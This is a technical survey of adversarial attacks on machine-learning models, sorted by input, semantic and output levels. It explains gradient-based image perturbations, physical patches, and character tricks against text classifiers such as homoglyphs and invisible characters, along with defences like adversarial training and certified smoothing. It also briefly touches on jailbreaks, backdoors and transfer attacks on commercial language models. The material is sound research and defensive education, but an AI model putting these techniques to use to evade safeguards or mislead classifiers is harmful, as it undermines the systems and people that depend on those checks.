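# Attacks on machine-learning models by attack surface: input, meaning and output

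## A deployed model and where an adversary can act on it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attempts to make machine-learning models fail, and of defences against them. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a fraud filter, for example, engineers collect past messages labelled "fraud" or "legitimate", and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its answers mostly match the labels. The engineers then fix the parameters and deploy the model, which means using it on messages that nobody has labelled. A model that sorts inputs into classes, as this one does, is called a classifier. Generative models produce new text, images, sound or code.

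An adversary is anyone who deliberately tries to make a model, or the system around it, fail. Spammers were among the first. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to the mid-2000s, when researchers showed that slight edits to a spam message could get it past filters. It objects to the common practice of dating the field from 2014, when work on image recognition drew wide attention to the subject.

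A spammer can change only the message. Other adversaries can reach other parts of the system, and the part they can reach affects which attacks they can carry out.

### One request through the system

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), describes a deployed model as one stage in a pipeline. The system collects an input, converts it to digital form, runs the model on it, and passes the output to a person or another system that acts on it. Choosing a final output and delivering it are worth treating as separate steps because adversaries can interfere with both.

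When a self-driving car approaches a stop sign, a camera collects the light, and software turns the picture into a grid of pixel values, perhaps after resizing it or adjusting the contrast. The model uses the grid to compute a probability for each class of sign it was trained to recognize. A rule then selects a single answer, for example the most probable class. The control software receives that answer and brakes the car.

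In symbols, call the raw input *x*, the preprocessing *g*, the model *h* and the rule that picks the answer *d*. The system's answer is

*y* = *d*(*h*(*g*(*x*))).

The recipient acts on the answer it receives, which equals *y* only if nothing changed it on the way.

Preprocessing matters to both defenders and adversaries. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defensive layer that removes stray characters, standardizes capitalization and corrects obvious typos before a request reaches a language model. This blocks any attack that depends on those details, so an adversary who can act only at the start of the pipeline needs a change that still works after preprocessing. Papernot and colleagues describe one such case, in which Kurakin and colleagues printed doctored images, photographed the printouts and fed the photographs to an image classifier,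 which still misclassified them.

The model's probabilities rarely leave the system unchanged, so choosing the output is a separate step. An intrusion detector may raise an alarm only when its confidence passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, an adversary who lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.85 prevents the alarm, even though "attack" is still the model's top answer. When a language model generates text, this step repeats. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), a rule picks one, and the system appends it to the text and runs the model again. Some developers use this step to add a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in the generated text that a detector with the right key can find.

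That detector is one of three kinds of recipient at the end of the pipeline. The others are people, who may notice that an answer is odd, and programs, which usually act on whatever they receive. A detector examines the output to answer a question about it, such as whether a particular model produced it, and an adversary can do damage here by altering content that the model generated correctly.

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a guide maintained by a large group of security practitioners, states that "The model is not the system." Even if a model is found to be secure, the application, tools and document search built around it may not be.

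### Surface, threat model and goals

An attack surface is the set of points at which an adversary can act on a system. The *attack surface* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary includes every point on a system's boundary where someone could try to get in, disturb the system or take data out. Papernot and colleagues define the attack surface of a machine-learning system by the stages of its pipeline, where an adversary can interfere with how the system gathers and processes data, corrupt the model or tamper with its output.

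*Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) adopts almost the same pipeline, but describes output tampering as a result of manipulating the data rather than as a separate action. This small change in wording leaves no place for an adversary who acts only after the model has finished.

A threat model states what the adversary wants, knows and can do. Without one, "this model is robust" means very little, because the same content can be harmless or very harmful depending on where it is placed. *Poisoned into Action* (2026) tested this on workflows in which a model's decision triggers an action. Misleading text led to ten wrong actions when it was in the description of the current state, but none when the same strategy was used in documents appended to the input. Putting the same false information in the outer instructions led to the wrong action in all 60 runs,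 and 30 of them broke a security rule. The placements also differed in wording, length and amount of evidence, as the paper acknowledges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of placement. Still, a gap between none and 60 out of 60 is hard to attribute to those other differences alone.

What the adversary wants usually comes under one of four headings. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by NIST, use three for all models and add a fourth for generative ones:

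- **Integrity.** The adversary wants wrong answers, such as a fraudulent message marked legitimate.
- **Availability.** The adversary wants the system to be slow, unreliable or out of service. Some attacks use inputs that take an unusual amount of computation. Papernot and colleagues give the example of images that force a self-driving car to stop dead, which on a highway would stop everyone else too.
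- **Privacy.** The adversary wants information, for instance whether a certain patient's records were in the training data, or the model's parameters themselves.
- **Misuse.** The adversary wants the model to produce harmful material that its developers trained it to refuse. An input that achieves this is a jailbreak.

Papernot and colleagues note that adversaries often attack integrity and availability by the same means, so the two are less distinct in practice than in the list. Privacy is more distinct, since an adversary can often learn a model's secrets by sending ordinary-looking queries and studying the replies, without altering anything.

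### What the adversary knows and aims at

In a white-box attack, the adversary knows all of the model's internals, including its architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the adversary can only send queries and see the answers. Usage varies a little. Papernot and colleagues call an attack white-box if the adversary has some inside information, whereas Vassilev and colleagues require full knowledge and call everything in between grey-box.

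White-box access is often unrealistic for a bank's filter or a commercial chatbot, but researchers study it because it tests a defence against the worst case. It is also less rare than these examples suggest, because companies ship compressed models inside phone apps, and a capable adversary can extract the model from the app.

A black-box adversary can query the target many times, train a substitute model on the answers, design an attack using full knowledge of the substitute's internals, and then try it on the target. This often works because inputs that fool one model tend to fool others trained for the same task. Chakraborty and colleagues divide black-box adversaries by what they can collect. Some choose their own queries, some only observe other people's queries and the answers, and some know only what sort of data the target was trained on. Chakraborty and colleagues call the first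 kind "adaptive", but an adaptive attack more commonly means one that the adversary designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. This report uses the more common meaning.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer *t* that the adversary picked in advance. Let *f* be the whole chain from input to answer, and let the perturbation *r* be the difference between the original input *x* and the altered one. If the original answer *f*(*x*) was correct, an untargeted attack needs *f*(*x* + *r*) ≠ *f*(*x*), and a targeted attack needs *f*(*x* + *r*) = *t*. The targeted condition is much stricter when there are a thousand image classes. A fraud filter with two possible verdicts can give only one wrong answer, so the two conditions are the same.

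This vocabulary developed around attacks through the model's input, and it fits attacks on the output less well. Someone who rewrites a verdict in transit needs access to the channel that carries it, but no knowledge of the model.

### Deployment and training

The attacks described here target models whose training is over. In attacks on training, usually called poisoning, the adversary damages the model by adding false examples to the training data, changing labels, or interfering with the parameters or the training code. Surveys often treat these attacks separately because they require very different access from what an outside user has. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), which sorted 2,521 groups of attacks on language models, left 414 types of training attack out of its taxonomy for this reason.

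Some attacks involve both training and deployment. In a backdoor attack, the adversary plants a trigger pattern during training and presents it to the finished model later. Some systems, including spam filters, keep learning after deployment, so an adversary can gradually change the model just by sending it inputs.

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* defines attacks at the time of use as those that run through the model's input interface. Changing a finished answer also happens at the time of use, but it doesn't go through that interface. It requires no access to training or parameters either, so it fits neither of the paper's categories.

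### Three levels of attack

One way to make room for it is to sort attacks on deployed models into three levels.

An **input-level attack** alters the raw form of what the model reads, such as pixels, characters or tokens, or adds material to it. A **semantic-level attack** may change the form freely but must preserve the meaning or, for program code, the function. An **output-level attack** alters what a model has already produced, before anyone checks or uses it.

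Suppose a bank runs a filter over messages to its customers. One message warns a customer that their account is in danger and asks them to move their savings to a new one. The filter marks it "fraud" and the bank's software blocks it, but the adversary wants it to get through.

They could swap some of the letters for lookalikes from other alphabets. The message would look the same on the customer's screen, but to a computer, a Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "а" are different characters with different code numbers. The telltale words therefore break up into tokens that were rare in the filter's training data, and the filter labels the message "legitimate". Whoever maintains the preprocessing can stop this by adding a step that maps lookalikes back to ordinary letters, without changing the model.

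The adversary could instead reword the message, making the same request of the customer in calm, unfamiliar phrasing and ordinary characters. Preprocessing then has nothing to repair, so the people who train the filter have to make it detect fraudulent requests that don't resemble its training examples.

The third option is to leave the message alone and change the filter's output. The filter reads the message and correctly answers "fraud", but the adversary changes the answer to "legitimate" before it reaches the bank's software. OWASP, the security foundation behind the AI Exchange, included this in its 2023 list of machine-learning risks as "output integrity attack". Retraining the filter would not help, because the adversary could change even a perfect filter's answers. Whoever runs the connection can defend against the attack by having the filter sign each verdict cryptographically and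 having the software reject any verdict whose signature doesn't match.

In each case the customer gets the fraudulent message. Anyone who can send a message can try the first two methods, but the third requires access to the internal systems of the bank or its supplier. A test of the filter's accuracy on altered messages could reveal the first two weaknesses but not the third. If the bank rents its filter from a supplier, responsibility is divided in a similar way. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, the supplier in such arrangements operates the model, while its customer, here the bank, remains responsible for securing its own application and for how it handles the output.

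The example also shows that "input" and "output" name positions in the pipeline, while "semantic" names a restriction on the change, which must preserve meaning. The reworded message enters at the same point as the one with lookalike letters, and most of the literature classes both as evasion, the general term for misleading a deployed model through its input. Lookalike letters also preserve the meaning, at least for a human reader, but they exploit how the computer encodes text, whereas rewording exploits limits in the model's ability to recognize fraud in unfamiliar wording. A person can also reword what a model has written, so a change that preserves meaning can be made to the output too.

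The word "semantic" has an older, almost opposite sense in security. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) traces it to Bruce Schneier, who used "semantic attack" for attacks on the meaning people find in information, rather than on its physical form or syntax. Phishing is the standard example, so the fraudulent message is a semantic attack on the customer in Schneier's sense, whichever of the three methods gets it past the filter.

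The three-level division is a way of arranging the literature and has no official standing. The three names do not appear together in NIST's taxonomy or the OWASP AI Exchange's overview of threats. They are also absent from the published summary of *ISO/IEC 27090*, the international standard on threats to AI systems published in October 2026, and from the public description of CEN/CLC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard tied to the EU's AI Act. The closest official match is *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) from AISI Japan, the Japanese government's AI safety institute. It sorts attacks by four surfaces: training, model, input and output. It has no semantic category, and its output group consists of attacks that extract secrets by studying a model's answers, so the altered verdict does not clearly fit there either.

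## Input-level attacks by small changes to images and sound

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Sound is also a list of numbers, and a recording with 16,000 samples a second reaches the same count in under ten seconds. An adversary can raise or lower each number slightly. Nearly all combinations of small changes leave the model's answer the same, so the adversary has to search for one that changes it.

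Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated the search for small changes that mislead an image classifier *f* as an optimization problem. Given an image *x* and a wrong label *t*, they looked for the smallest perturbation *r* that makes *f*(*x* + *r*) = *t* while keeping every pixel value of *x* + *r* between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image. This problem is hard to solve exactly when *f* is a deep neural network, a model that passes its input through many layers of simple calculations. They therefore used L-BFGS, a standard numerical optimizer, on an approximate version, and it found a barely visible change for every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a set of unrelated altered photographs "ostrich". The paper named such inputs adversarial examples.

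Most later work turns the problem round. The adversary fixes a size limit ε and looks for the perturbation within it that most increases the model's loss:

maximize *L*(θ, *x* + *r*, *y*) over all *r* with ‖*r*‖ ≤ ε.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and *y* for the correct label. Training reduces the loss *L*. For classifiers, the loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%. A higher loss does not guarantee a wrong answer, so researchers measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

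### Measuring the size of a change

The bars in ‖*r*‖ stand for a measure of size, and the literature mostly uses one of three. L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares and take the root. L0 counts how many pixels changed at all, by however much. They rank the same changes very differently:

| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L∞ |
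|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 2/255 | 50,176 | 3.04 | 0.008 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |
| A 20 × 20 square goes from black to white | 400 | 34.6 | 1 |

The change in the top row is almost invisible, yet it is the largest of all by L0, and by L2 it is larger than a white dot on a black background. An adversary limited by L∞ will change every pixel slightly, while one limited by L0 will change a few pixels drastically. A claim of robustness therefore needs both a measure and a limit, such as "L∞, 8/255".

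Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly. Some researchers object that requiring changes to be small is the wrong constraint altogether. Changes to pose or lighting alter far too many pixels to fit within any of these limits. The measures remain popular because computers can check them instantly and optimizers can work with them.

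### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose a simple model multiplies each of its 150,528 inputs by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results to get a score, and outputs "stop sign" if the score is above zero. The attacker may change each input by 2/255, which is two steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file.

If the adversary lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one, all the changes push the score down. The total shift is

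150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18.

If the adversary picks the directions by coin toss, most of the changes cancel. The shift then averages zero, with a standard deviation of

√150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.003.

Suppose the score starts at 0.5, which the usual conversion turns into a 62% probability of "stop sign". The aligned change lowers the score to −0.68, or 34%, which flips the answer. For a random change to flip the answer, its effect on the score would have to be 164 standard deviations from the average. The two changes are the same size by L∞, L2 and L0 and differ only in direction, so a model's tolerance of random noise is very weak evidence about its tolerance of an adversary.

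Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits, so strong that the digits were hardly readable, and a classifier still labeled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

The aligned shift also depends on the number of inputs. With the same weights, it shrinks to 0.006 for a 28 by 28 grey image, which has only 784 inputs. Models with fewer inputs tend to have larger weights, so the real contrast is less extreme. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, based their explanation of adversarial examples on this arithmetic. They tested it on a model that really is a weighted sum, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the aligned direction. That change is much larger than 2/255, but people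 can still read the digits.

Unlike a linear model, a deep network has no single list of weights. The effect of raising one pixel depends on all the others, so the best direction for an attack changes as the adversary alters the image. Many networks are made up of linear pieces, each with its own effective weights. Goodfellow and colleagues assumed that an image and its adversarial version are close enough for one linear piece to describe both. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and concluded that it is false, because the line between the two images crosses many pieces, more than lines in random directions do.

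Carlini and Wagner also measured the network's score for the target label along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. On 1,000 test images from each of two datasets, the score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes, since a chain of short segments can be nearly straight. In that case, the slope at the starting image is a useful guide to the best direction, but an adversary who relies on it for the whole distance will miss some successful attacks.

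### From one step to a full search

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses the starting slope and nothing else. The gradient ∇*L* lists, for each input, how quickly the loss would rise if that input rose. Training already relies on a procedure called backpropagation to compute such slopes for the parameters, and the same procedure gives them for the inputs in a single pass. FGSM keeps only the signs:

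*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*(θ, *x*, *y*)).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every input value by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss. For a targeted attack, the adversary computes the loss for the target label *t* instead and subtracts the step rather than adding it. If the model is a weighted sum of its inputs, FGSM finds the worst change that the L∞ limit allows. For an L2 limit, the adversary moves along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes this variant.

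One deep network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images of handwritten digits at ε = 0.25. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%, so a rule that rejects uncertain answers would have caught few of them.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₖ + α · sign(∇*L*(θ, *x*ₖ, *y*))).

The step length is α, and Π brings the result back inside the limit if it falls outside. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, a pixel value that began at 100/255 has to stay between 92/255 and 108/255, so Π clips values outside that range to the nearer bound. Recomputing the gradient at each step lets the adversary follow the curvature of the loss, which FGSM ignores.

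In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) compared FGSM with PGD on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. Their network, trained to resist attack, classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The one-step FGSM test therefore overstated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points compared with the twenty-step test.

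To test whether a better search could find more damaging perturbations, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with nearly the same loss and no large outliers. They conjecture that any attack using only gradients will do about as well as PGD. The results are good evidence that PGD is a reasonable test, though a rare, much worse perturbation that gradients don't lead to could still exist.

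The Carlini-Wagner attack goes back to the older question of the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. It minimizes

‖*r*‖ + *c* · *m*(*x* + *r*), where *m*(*x*′) = max( max*ᵢ*≠*ₜ* *Z*ᵢ(*x*′) − *Z*ₜ(*x*′), −κ ).

The *Z* values are logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities in its last step. The value *m* is the highest logit among the other labels minus the target's logit. If "stop sign" has a logit of 6 and the target "speed limit" has 2, *m* is 4, and it reaches 0 when the two are equal. A positive κ makes the optimizer continue until the target's logit leads by κ. The constant *c* sets the balance between reaching the target label and keeping the change small, and the attack searches for the smallest *c* that still works. When comparing possible objectives, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimization steps in each, whereas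 FGSM takes one step.

Working with logits matters because when a network gives a class a probability near 100%, small changes to the image barely change that probability, and its gradient is close to zero. A defence called defensive distillation relied on this, perhaps without its designers realizing it. They trained one network normally, then trained a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities, and the second ended up with very large logits. This reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses logits, succeeded on 100% of images.

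*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) shows that older attacks need only small changes to defeat defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner scaled the logits back down and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of handwritten digits by altering 4.7% of the pixels on average, or about 37 of 784. Defensive distillation had hidden the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Attacks that ignore how a defence works can easily miss this, so researchers now expect a new defence to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with that defence in mind.

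### Attacking without the gradient

A black-box adversary cannot run backpropagation on the target, but can estimate the gradient from queries. The simplest method is to raise one input value slightly, see how the reported probability changes, and repeat for every value. For a 224 by 224 colour image, a single gradient takes 150,529 queries. Practical attacks use fewer queries by changing many values at once. The Square Attack adds square blocks of colour at random and keeps those that bring the model closer to a mistake. If the system returns only a label, an adversary can start from an image the model already misclassifies and move it gradually towards the original, undoing any step that makes the answer correct.

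Transfer attacks use examples made on a substitute model, so they can avoid querying the target. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer between two small networks for handwritten digits. Examples made on the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, while those made on the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Stronger random noise caused no errors in the smaller network, so the effect was real, but it was still unreliable.

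Success also depends on how closely the adversary's model resembles the target. Mądry and colleagues attacked their hardened CIFAR-10 network, which had 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images, with seven-step PGD examples made on other models. Its accuracy fell to 64.2% when the examples came from a separately trained copy hardened in the same way, but only to 86.0% when they came from an unhardened copy. Testing a hardened model only with examples from an unhardened substitute can therefore make it seem almost immune to attack.

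Transfer attacks have since become much more effective against commercial models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% for attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 made without access to the models' internals. These are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

White-box adversaries can also attack a vision-language model through its vision encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers for the much larger language model to process. If the encoder misrepresents the picture, the language model has no other source of information about what it showed. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that computes gradients through the encoder alone, which takes considerably less memory and time than an attack through the whole model. The attack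 remained effective on several models.

### Patches, signs and loudspeakers

An adversary who can only put something in front of a camera faces harder conditions. The printed photographs that Kurakin and colleagues used showed that a perturbation can survive a printer and a camera. A road sign also appears at many distances and angles, in sun and rain, and a pattern that depends on exact pixel values may blur away. The usual answer is to search for a change that works on average over many simulated views:

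maximize the average of *L*(θ, *v*(*x* + *r*), *y*) over random views *v*.

Each transformation *v* rotates, resizes, brightens or blurs the altered object. The adversary can still use gradient methods by averaging the gradients over a sample of transformations.

An attacker in the physical world cannot change everything the camera sees, such as the sky behind a sign. Physical attacks therefore tend to confine the change to a small

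region, such as stickers on the sign or a printed patch next to an object, and allow almost any colour inside it. The change is easy to see, but people may take it for graffiti or decoration.

The linear example gives a rough idea of how small a patch can be. If every input starts at 0.5, a patch can move each one it covers by up to 0.5 in either direction. To shift the score by 1.18, it has to cover 2,361 inputs, or 787 pixels, which is a square of about 28 by 28 and 1.6% of the picture. Real patches have to be larger or stronger than this because they must work from many positions and printers cannot reproduce every colour.

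With sound, an attack passes through a loudspeaker and a room instead of a printer and a camera. Carlini and Wagner describe earlier research on audio that speech-recognition software treats as a command but people don't hear as speech. Such audio, played in a video, could make a phone open a malicious web page. They point out that these hidden commands are not strictly adversarial examples, because they don't have to resemble any original recording. The commands are still input-level attacks, since they work through the raw signal. The software in that research used older statistical techniques rather than neural networks.

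### Training on attacks

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. Instead of minimizing the loss on the training images, the developer minimizes the loss on the worst version of each image within the limit:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over ‖*r*‖ ≤ ε of *L*(θ, *x* + *r*, *y*) ].

Each step of adversarial training attacks the current batch of images, usually with PGD, and then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. The attack has to be repeated at each step because old adversarial examples become less effective as the parameters change.

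Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version of adversarial training on handwritten digits, using FGSM examples. The network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A control network, trained on images in which each pixel had moved by ε in a random direction, still had an error rate of 86.2%. Training on random noise helped very little, as expected, because random changes to many pixels tend to cancel out.

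Mądry and colleagues found that when the allowed changes are large, a network trained on FGSM can learn to handle the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces and still have no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD examples avoided this in large enough networks, but small ones assigned every image to the same class. A larger network helps because the boundary between two classes has to bend around the whole box of allowed changes at each training image, instead of only passing on the correct side of a point.

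The defence also requires much more computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step. The defence also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 hardened models with ordinary ones. Where an accuracy figure was available for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, the hardened models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the dataset and the limit. If a company's system is rarely attacked, the defence could easily lead to more mistakes overall.

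### A guarantee from random noise

Adversarial training offers no proof that a stronger attack will fail, but randomized smoothing does offer one for altered images within a stated distance of the original. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turn any classifier *f* into a new one that adds random noise to the image many times, runs *f* on every noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer. The noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve) with standard deviation σ.

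Let *p*_A be the probability that *f* gives the most frequent answer on a noisy copy, and *p*_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation with an L2 size below

*R* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

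If σ = 0.5 and *f* answers "stop sign" on 90% of noisy copies and "yield" on the other 10%, then *R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64. The adversary could change one value by 163/255 without changing the answer. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 inputs, each can change by only about 0.4/255. The change of 2/255 per input in the linear example has an L2 size of 3.04, nearly five times the certified radius.

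The proof considers the worst classifier that fits the observed probabilities. When the adversary shifts the image by *r*, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. With two classes, the shift does the most damage when the boundary between them is flat and at right angles to *r*. The probability of the original answer then falls from *p*_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − ‖*r*‖/σ), and stays above one half as long as ‖*r*‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*_A). Every other classifier that fits the probabilities does at least as well, so the proof does not depend on how *f* works inside. This is a large advantage, because methods that prove robustness by analysing a network's calculations had not scaled to large image classifiers.

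Nobody can compute *p*_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates a lower bound from noisy copies of the image. With 1,000 copies, even a unanimous vote supports only *p*_A ≥ 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, which caps the guaranteed radius at about 2.5σ. More copies raise the cap but take more computation for each image. A larger σ also extends the radius, but heavy noise hides what is in the picture.

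On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers on 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. The share fell to 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3, where accuracy on unaltered images was down to 44%. Later methods put a denoiser in front of *f* so that an ordinary classifier can handle the noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that these denoisers misestimate the noise and leave images unlike those *f* was trained on. It reported that training *f* to tolerate the difference gave the best certified L2 accuracy to that date on datasets including ImageNet.

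### How robust the best models are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests hardened image classifiers under fixed conditions. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255. It evaluates each model with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes the Square Attack and two refined versions of PGD. If someone finds a more damaging attack on a model, the leaderboard lowers that model's score.

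In April 2026 the top model classified 73.71% of images correctly under attack and 93.68% without one. An ordinary model scored 0.0% under attack and 94.78% without one. The network from Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% under attack, so defences have improved considerably since 2017. Progress has slowed, though. Bartoldson and colleagues published the top model in 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best score under attack was 42.66%.

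A fixed set of attacks is not enough to measure robustness, as the runner-up on CIFAR-10 shows. It adds an unusual operation to the top model and scores 75.28% against AutoAttack, which is why Bunzel ranks it first. Attacks adapted to the added operation lower its score to 73.10%, below the top model's. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers used adversarial examples made for the model it was based on.

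More computing power will probably not close the remaining gap in robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness grows with model size and with the amount and quality of data, and used the results to plan the training of their best model on 300 million synthetic images. They predict that robustness will level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would require about 10³⁰ calculations, which would take 25,000 top-end chips about 3,000 years.

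They also showed people the images that had fooled their model and estimated that human accuracy under the same attack is also about 90%. In roughly one image in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted, even though no pixel value had changed by more than 8/255. The benchmark still uses the original label, so it counts a correct description of such an image as an error.

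## Input-level attacks on text: characters, tokens and planted instructions

An adversary can change a pixel value in an image by 2/255 without anyone noticing, but text doesn't allow such small steps. A language model receives a sequence of tokens, each from a fixed list (its vocabulary), and there is no token halfway between "good" and "bad". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a white-box adversary can compute a gradient for those numbers just as for pixels. But a small step along the gradient gives numbers that no token, and so no text, would produce.

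Changes to text are also easy to see. A reader who would miss a slight shift in every pixel of a photograph will usually notice one wrong word in a short message. Researchers usually measure the size of a change by counting the characters or words that differ, the counterpart of L0 for images. The number of possible changes is finite, but there are too many to try them all. A 200-character message written in a 96-character alphabet has 19,000 possible single-character substitutions and about 180 million pairs of substitutions.

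Attackers get around these limits by changing characters in ways people overlook, using the gradient to choose which tokens to swap, or adding whole sentences that the model follows as instructions.

### Characters that people overlook

The lookalike letters in the bank example work because people read shapes, while a model receives the characters' code numbers, which almost always follow the Unicode standard. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) pointed out that language models had no built-in information about which characters look alike. Replacing characters with lookalikes substantially reduced the performance of leading models on several tasks but affected people only mildly or not at all.

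Attackers can exploit a similar gap with typos. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) examines a classifier that builds its representation of a word from the letters. Changing "local" to "loral" made "moral" and "coral" the nearest words in the classifier's representation, though most readers would still see a misspelt "local". Models that work with units larger than letters may not have the misspelt word in their vocabulary. Older models replace it with a placeholder for unknown words, and newer ones break it into fragments.

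In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) limited their attacks to four kinds of change that leave the text looking the same on screen. Invisible characters take up no space, but the model receives them as extra tokens, and placing one inside a word also splits the word into pieces. Homoglyphs are lookalike letters. Reorderings store letters in one order and display them in another, using the control characters that let right-to-left and left-to-right scripts share a line. Deletions add a character followed by a backspace, so the screen shows neither but the model receives both.

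They tested eight models, three of them commercial, on translation, detecting toxic comments, judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding names in text, and recognizing sentiment. The adversary had black-box access with unlimited queries. They allowed zero to five changes to each text and used differential evolution to search for the most damaging positions. This method keeps a population of candidate edits (32 here), combines them at random, and retains those that do more damage. Attacks took an average of 18 seconds for a toxic comment and about seven minutes for a translation.

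Every model was vulnerable. A single change significantly reduced performance, and three made most of the models useless. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on the classifier, probably because its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, discards them.

With five changes, targeted attacks succeeded up to 80.0% of the time on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Because that task has only three labels, unaltered text would count as a success about a third of the time, so the attack added roughly 47 percentage points. When the model returned only its answer, without probabilities, the success rate was still 79.6%. Attacks on name-finding succeeded up to 90.2% of the time, but a single wrongly labelled token counted as a success.

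These attacks depend on a difference between stored and displayed text, so Boucher and colleagues tried to remove it by drawing each text as an image and using character recognition to read it back before passing it to the translation model. This stopped all the invisible characters, reorderings and deletions, and most of the homoglyphs, but it lowered translation quality on unaltered text by 6.2%. Preprocessing takes less computation. It can strip invisible characters, put reordered text back into the displayed order and map lookalikes to ordinary letters, although a complete map is hard to make because Unicode is so large. Stripping needs care because, as Graves (2026) notes in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, some Indian scripts and emoji need zero-width characters to display correctly.

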